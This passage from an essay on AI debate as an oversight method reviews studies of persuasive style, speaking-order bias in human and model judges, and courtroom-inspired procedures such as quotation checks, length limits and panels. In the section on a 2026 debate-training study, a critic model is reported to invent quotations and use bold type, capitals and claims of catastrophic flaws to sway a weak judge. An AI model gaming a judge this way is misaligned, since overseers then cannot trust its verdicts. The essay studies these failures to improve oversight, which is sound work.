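Liu and colleagues had six language models judge each styled debate first, and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the styled side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore describe styled arguments that had already swayed at least one model, and ordinary jargon or long-windedness may have less effect. But training a model to win debates also selects for whatever works, and far more intensively, so the selected debates may fairly represent what a trained debater would produce, or even understate its effect.

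That remains a guess, because the researchers told the debaters which style to use. The experiment shows that these styles can sway people, but not that models would learn them if rewarded for winning.

A more serious limit is that the opponent never answered the styled wording. If a debater offered a false choice between two explanations, nobody pointed out a third. Keeping the opponent's words fixed makes the comparison clean, but it removes the exchange that is supposed to protect the judge. A live opponent might have reduced the effect, but we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

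The evidence was also unusually balanced. Each side had the same number of planned reasons, and both had to reach the same high score for debating quality from a model grader. Style should matter most when the merits barely favor either side. If the false side has the favored style, the measured pull of 0.37 in log-odds lowers a judge's accuracy from 50 to 41 percent. A judge who would otherwise be right 88 percent of the time, as people were in the debates with verified quotations, drops only to 84 percent. This assumes that the pull stays the same as the evidence gets stronger, which nobody has tested.

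The debates also cover only four stories. Having 369 judges reduces uncertainty about how people respond to these debates, but not about how they would respond to other stories, let alone to scientific claims.

### Does it help to speak first?

Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second (p < 0.001). The gap was wider in the plain debates, at 75 versus 32 percent. The small number of stories matters even more for this result than for the first.

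Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order because the true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. But the true side kept the same position in every version of a story, so the comparison is also between two pairs of stories, and one pair may have been easier. In the table below, the judges' figures cover the people who explained their verdicts. The last column shows the culprit's share of the guilty votes cast against the two suspects on the mystery website.

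| Story | True side spoke | Judges who were right | Website readers' votes for the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | First | 72% | 84% |
| Diamond necklace | First | 66% | 53% |
| Stolen trophy | Second | 51% | 86% |
| Missing briefcase | Second | 29% | 58% |

If order made no difference and the stories only varied in difficulty, the two easiest would still both be in the first pair one time in six. The tiny p-value comes from counting each judge as an independent test of speaking order, when there were in effect only four tests.

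Two comparisons suggest that difficulty isn't the whole explanation, though neither is decisive. Website readers, who had the full stories, did about equally well on both pairs, but they had clues that the debaters may have left out. The six language models also judged the plain debates, and they named the culprit in 5 of 12 verdicts when the true side spoke first and 8 of 12 when it spoke second. If the first speakers had simply had better cases, the models should have shown the opposite pattern, but models have their own biases about speaking order.

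The obvious test is to run each debate in both orders. Khan and colleagues did something similar by swapping the positions of the two answers. They found that position made little difference to people judging debates, but mattered more to people who had to answer without reading one. Position may therefore have the most influence on judges who have little other information, which would include those in the detective debates, who did barely better than guessing. A first-speaker advantage among human judges is plausible, but 22 points is not a reliable estimate of its size.

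### Why model judges favoured the second speaker

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* reports the opposite pattern with a language model as the judge. Four models debated 145 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore a struggling student's cheating. In the sequential debates, the second debater saw the first one's latest argument before replying. Each of the six pairings of models produced 290 debates. In five of the six pairings, the second debater won significantly more than the half expected with an unbiased judge.

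These results can both be right, because speaking second meant different things in the two experiments. Over three sequential rounds, the second debater can answer all three of the opponent's speeches, while the first can answer only two. The second speaker in the detective debates had no such advantage, because both sides made their arguments independently and each rebuttal addressed the accusation the researchers had planned for the other side, not the opponent's actual words. Speaking order there changed only what the judge read first. The experiments also used different judges and different kinds of questions, with one posing moral dilemmas and the other asking who the culprit was.

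The size of the second-speaker advantage is also uncertain because the first debater chose which position to defend. It chose after reading a description of a judge whose views conflicted with its own, and debaters tended to pick the position that this judge would like. But the model that decided the debate had instructions to be objective, not to play that judge, and debaters generally won more often when they defended what they already believed. The first debater may therefore have lost partly because it chose the position it was less likely to win with. Each model took a turn at going first, but this doesn't separate the effect of speaking order from the effect of choosing, because the first speaker always made the choice.

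Other work with older models suggests that both the extra reply and position alone can affect verdicts. When GPT-4 judged competitive four-team debates in *Debatrix* (2024), it always picked one of the two teams that spoke in the second half, usually the last. *Debatrix* suggests that the last speaker seems more convincing because nobody can reply to them. But *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 leaned towards whichever answer label came second in its instructions, where coming second gives neither side an extra reply.

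The order bias can also reverse when there is no separate judge. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports a bias towards the first speaker among models that debate in turn. Models often revise their answers after seeing what others have said, so an early speaker can influence both the later speakers and the outcome.

Kenton and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), found no significant difference in model judges' accuracy between sequential debates and simultaneous ones, in which neither side sees the other's current argument. They concluded that the second speaker's extra reply was unimportant. But accuracy is a poor way to detect such an advantage. If the true side speaks second in half the debates, a judge who leans towards the second speaker gains correct verdicts in those debates and loses them in the rest.

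Simultaneous turns remove the extra reply. Showing each debate in both orders balances out the effect of position over many debates, but a person who reads a single transcript still has to read one side first. Carro and colleagues used both methods in their 2026 experiments, partly because of the earlier finding about second speakers.

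## Procedures that help judges follow the evidence

Showing each debate in both orders is one way to keep an irrelevant cue from determining who wins. Other procedures restrict what advocates may say, change how the judge works through the case, or combine the verdicts of several judges. As with opposing experts, the test of a procedure is whether it makes judges better at telling true claims from false ones or only more doubtful of both.

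### What advocates may say

Debaters can invent evidence when the judge cannot read the text, so Khan and colleagues verified the quotations. Suppose the story contains a passage that seems to support the answer for 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Debaters can then produce a verified quotation three times as often for right answers as for wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. If they can make up a passage whenever the story lacks one, every answer comes with a quotation and the ratio falls to 1.

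In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play two roles in debates about maths problems. As the solver it wrote a solution, and as the critic it argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model judged whether the answer was right, and its decisions determined the reward for both roles. When the researchers weakened the judge further by turning off its step-by-step reasoning, the critic learned to make up quotations routinely, and the judge was easily swayed.

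Checking quotations takes almost no effort and removes only false evidence, so it should help judges tell true claims from false ones without making them more doubtful in general. But it requires a text that both sides accept, and it can't show that a study is sound, only that the study contains the quoted sentence.

Length limits are meant to stop judges from treating a longer case as a stronger one. In early runs without limits, the critic's replies grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long replies. Kenton and colleagues then set limits of 50 to 150 words and penalised the critic for exceeding them, which stabilised the training. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and did not decline afterwards, whereas without a critic it peaked at 72.6 percent and then declined.

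The limits also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that the judge may then miss flaws that a longer critique would have exposed. The critic also still used other tricks, such as writing in bold type and capitals and insisting that solutions contained catastrophic flaws.

Giving both sides the same limit can disadvantage the truthful one, since refuting a false claim often takes longer than making it. One remedy is an extra turn to reply. Letting the solver answer the critic raised the weakened judge's accuracy nearly to what the normal judge achieved without a reply, but in early tests it made no difference for the normal judge.

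All of these judges were language models. Carro and colleagues limited turns to 100 words to hold human readers' attention, but they did not compare different lengths, so the best limit for people is unknown.

### Balancing the order

Carro and colleagues prepared debates on 100 questions in both speaking orders, for a total of 200 versions. Suppose the truthful side would win 60 percent of the time if order made no difference, and that speaking first adds 10 points to a side's win rate. The truthful side then wins 70 percent of the time when it speaks first and 50 percent when it speaks second, which averages to the correct 60 percent.

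Order still affects every individual verdict, even though the average is right. A panel can reduce this effect if half its members read the arguments in one order and half in the other, because their leanings then tend to cancel in the vote. A language model can judge the same debate separately in each order, and comparing the two verdicts also shows how far to trust it. GPT-5-nano would fail that test, since it changed its verdict in 58 percent of reversed trials.

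All jurors in a trial hear the two sides in the same order. A court could vary which side opens from one trial to the next, but this would make the system fair only on average and would not help a defendant whose jury heard the more damaging side last.

### Questions and independent research

Cross-examination is supposed to expose testimony that only sounds reliable. According to *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error*, it protects jurors from a mistaken eyewitness only if three conditions are met: the lawyer knows what makes identifications unreliable, the jurors understand why those circumstances matter, and the jurors can apply that knowledge to the case. If each condition had a 70 percent chance of being met when the ones before it were, all three would be met about 34 percent of the time (0.7³).

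A judge who asks the questions directly needs much the same knowledge. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people questioned GPT-3.5, an older language model, about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each person had four questions with two possible answers. The model had originally answered three of the four correctly, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55 percent before the conversation to 71 percent after it, but they would have reached 75 percent by accepting the model's original answers.

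In 72 cases, someone reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the person caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from different replies. In another 20, the model gave the right answer this time. Questioning can therefore expose an inconsistent advocate, but it will probably work less well against a system or a coached witness whose story stays the same.

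Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both answers before they began asking questions. They moved less towards the model's original answer than the others did and ended up right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the others, but the difference was not significant. The researchers' planned test of whether these participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones also found no significant effect. An unplanned comparison suggested that they were, because they did significantly better when the model's original answer was wrong, with no matching loss when it was right.

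In a second study, the same researchers let people check the answers for themselves. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. Half also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written for that answer. Those with the list were right 73 percent of the time and those without it 74 percent. GPT-4's answers were right 75 percent of the time, so again neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer.

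Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they read it and rose again after the research, even when the answer was wrong. In the 2026 version of the study, Recchia and colleagues report that a common reason was that people had found nothing to contradict the answer. One participant wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer". In the cases where GPT-4 was wrong, experts judged that only 39 percent of the suggested points were likely to lead a layperson towards the truth.

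Failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence that an answer is right if people usually find none for wrong answers either. Suppose people find no contradiction for 95 percent of right answers and 80 percent of wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2, so someone who was 75 percent sure that an answer was right should be about 78 percent sure after a search finds nothing.

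Nobody argued against GPT-4 in this study. An opponent who knew where the contradiction was could have saved the participants much of their search. The result therefore points to the risk of leaving a layperson to check a single advocate, but it provides little evidence about research that follows a real debate.

### Rating each item before the verdict

Jurors who lean towards one side tend to reinterpret the remaining evidence to fit, and asking them to rate each item separately as they go may not prevent this. In Carbone's (2015) *It Must Have Been Him*, 306 mock jurors rated the evidence at several points in a criminal case, with the items in random order. Their ratings still drifted towards their early leanings, and they did not notice. Neither asking them to justify their decisions nor asking them to play devil's advocate reduced the drift.

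Rating items one at a time can also give the side that comes last more influence, as it did in Qiao and Lagnado's experiments.

Written ratings might be more useful if people made them before hearing the case, as participants did in Engel and colleagues' experiments. A juror could write down how much weight a confident eyewitness should get, then check before voting whether that view had changed. Neither Carbone nor Engel and colleagues tested whether this improves verdicts.

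### Directions and checklists

Courts mostly try to correct misleading cues by warning jurors about them. Since the 1970s, many American judges have used the *Telfaire* instruction, which reminds jurors to consider things like whether an eyewitness had a good view. In 2012, New Jersey adopted a much more detailed instruction, which explains how memory works and cautions that a witness's confidence alone may not show that an identification is reliable.

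Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, tested the new instruction on 335 people who watched a murder trial of about 35 minutes. In one version the police ran the identification properly, and in the other they made mistakes such as asking leading questions. The instruction cut convictions equally in both versions. The paper also describes an experiment by Greene on the *Telfaire* instruction, and one by Pawlenko and colleagues, who used 24 slides to teach 293 students about eyewitness evidence.

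In *Evaluating witness testimony*, Helm (2021) wrote a "training direction" that describes the research on false memory and gives examples. In the study, 411 British adults read about a killing in which two witnesses identified the defendant. In the strong version, both named him straight away and independently. In the weak version, one witness named him only after seeing him in the street the next day, and the other only after hearing his name from the first. Eight memory experts all thought the weak version did not justify a conviction.

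The table compares conviction rates with each direction against those with no direction or a standard one:

| Direction | Weak identification (before → after) | Strong identification (before → after) | Gap between strong and weak, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Telfaire* (Greene) | 3% → 3% | 41% → 7% | 38 → 4 |
| New Jersey (Papailiou and colleagues) | 23% → 9% | 26% → 12% | 3 → 3 |
| Slides (Pawlenko and colleagues) | about 30% → 16% | about 30% → 55% | about 0 → 39 |
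| Training direction (Helm) | 41% → 24% | 72% → 73% | 31 → 50 |

The *Telfaire* and New Jersey instructions made jurors more doubtful. With *Telfaire*, they almost stopped distinguishing strong identifications from weak ones. The slides and Helm's direction seem to have helped people tell the two apart, though the evidence for Helm's direction is only suggestive. The drop in the weak case was significant, but the difference between the effects on the weak and strong cases was not (p = 0.096). The New Jersey result is also limited, because so few people convicted after hearing the instruction that there was little room for a gap between weak and strong cases to appear.

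Helm suggests that ordinary warnings fail because they tell jurors that confident witnesses can be wrong without helping them judge whether a particular witness is. Jurors who hear a warning after the evidence may also have already formed an account of what happened, and apply the warning only where it suits that account. Helm therefore gave the direction before the evidence. A shorter warning, also given before the evidence but without the research and examples, did not significantly change verdicts. However, the examples in the longer direction closely matched the flaws in the weak case, which would be hard for a judge to arrange without knowing in advance which flaws will matter.

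Detail may matter less when the warning concerns a single cue. In *Keep it simple*, participants saw photo line-ups and a witness's statement of confidence, made either right after the identification or much later in court. Part of the New Jersey instruction led them to give less weight to high confidence in court. A simple directive from an expert worked even better. Such a warning can still let jurors rely on confidence at the first identification, which is better evidence.

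A court can also keep jurors from seeing how certain a witness seems when identifying the defendant at trial, so that they don't have to discount that certainty. Garrett (2020), in *Judging Eyewitness Evidence*, would prefer to ban courtroom identifications and have witnesses describe only what they saw at the scene and at the line-up.

Checklists make the judge consider the same points in every case. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich recommended them for professional judges in *Blinking on the Bench* (2007), because trained judges also rely heavily on intuition. Pawlenko and colleagues used slides in a similar way, taking students through the factors that make an identification reliable. Their study is encouraging, but students reading a short case are a poor guide to how experienced judges would use a checklist. Courts would also have to decide who presents such material to a jury.

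### Several judges instead of one

If each judge sometimes errs for reasons of their own, a majority vote removes many of the errors. When three judges are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges are each right 60 percent of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 64.8 percent of the time.

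Now suppose that all the judges respond to the same cue, such as a forceful style. Each is right 80 percent of the time when the truthful side has it and 40 percent when the other side does. If each side has it equally often, a single judge is again right 60 percent of the time, but voting helps much less:

| Chance that the majority is right | One judge | Three judges | Seven judges | Very many judges |
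|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated | 60% | 65% | 71% | nearly 100% |
| Shared bias, truthful side has the cue | 80% | 90% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| Shared bias, false side has the cue | 40% | 35% | 29% | nearly 0% |
| Shared bias, average | 60% | 62% | 63% | about 50% |

A larger panel more reliably reaches the verdict the typical judge leans toward, whether or not that verdict is correct. When judges share a bias, a very large panel is less accurate on average than a single judge.

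Carro and colleagues tested voting by grouping the answers of people who had each read a debate. With majority voting, the groups were right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Weighting each vote by the member's confidence raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent. Under this weighting, one member who is 90 percent confident in an answer outvotes two who are each 40 percent confident in the other, by 90 to 80.

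Accuracy rose 19.4 points with both methods, so weighting did not add to the improvement. Weighting gave higher accuracy before and after the debate, but by less than 3 points, which could easily be chance. Voting also exaggerates the effect of the debate, because it pushes accuracy away from 50 percent in either direction. In the main debate group and the group that went on to talk with other people, individual accuracy rose from about 47 to 61 percent. By the formula above, the accuracy of majorities of three would rise from 46 to 66 percent. The final group accuracy was only a few points higher than that of individuals.

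Giving confident judges more weight makes sense only if they are right more often. In this study, judges who were at least 75 percent confident after the debate were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all judges. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, however, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, so giving them extra weight would have been a mistake.

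Group discussion after the debate did not measurably improve accuracy. People met in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator and talked for 3 to 10 minutes. Individual accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it. Groups do much better on the Wason task, where a member can show the others why an answer is correct. In these debate discussions, members had little to offer each other beyond the arguments they had already read.

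Juries deliberate for longer, but their discussions may not change the outcome much either. Helm notes that research generally finds that jurors' individual verdicts strongly predict the verdict the jury reaches after deliberating. Deliberation is therefore unlikely to correct the verdict if a persuasive witness has misled most of the jurors. It can also make jurors' errors less independent, because one juror's mistaken memory may spread to the others. A written vote before the discussion would at least record each juror's own judgment.

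Carro and colleagues tested the effect of shared bias more directly by giving the AI judges on a panel true or false background beliefs about a topic. When every judge was a copy of the same model and most held the false belief, majority voting did not correct the error, and going from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. Requiring three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

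Discussion helped when the judges differed from one another. In panels of seven judges drawn from five models and given different invented personal backgrounds, accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent after discussion. The researchers changed the models and the backgrounds together, so either could explain the improvement.
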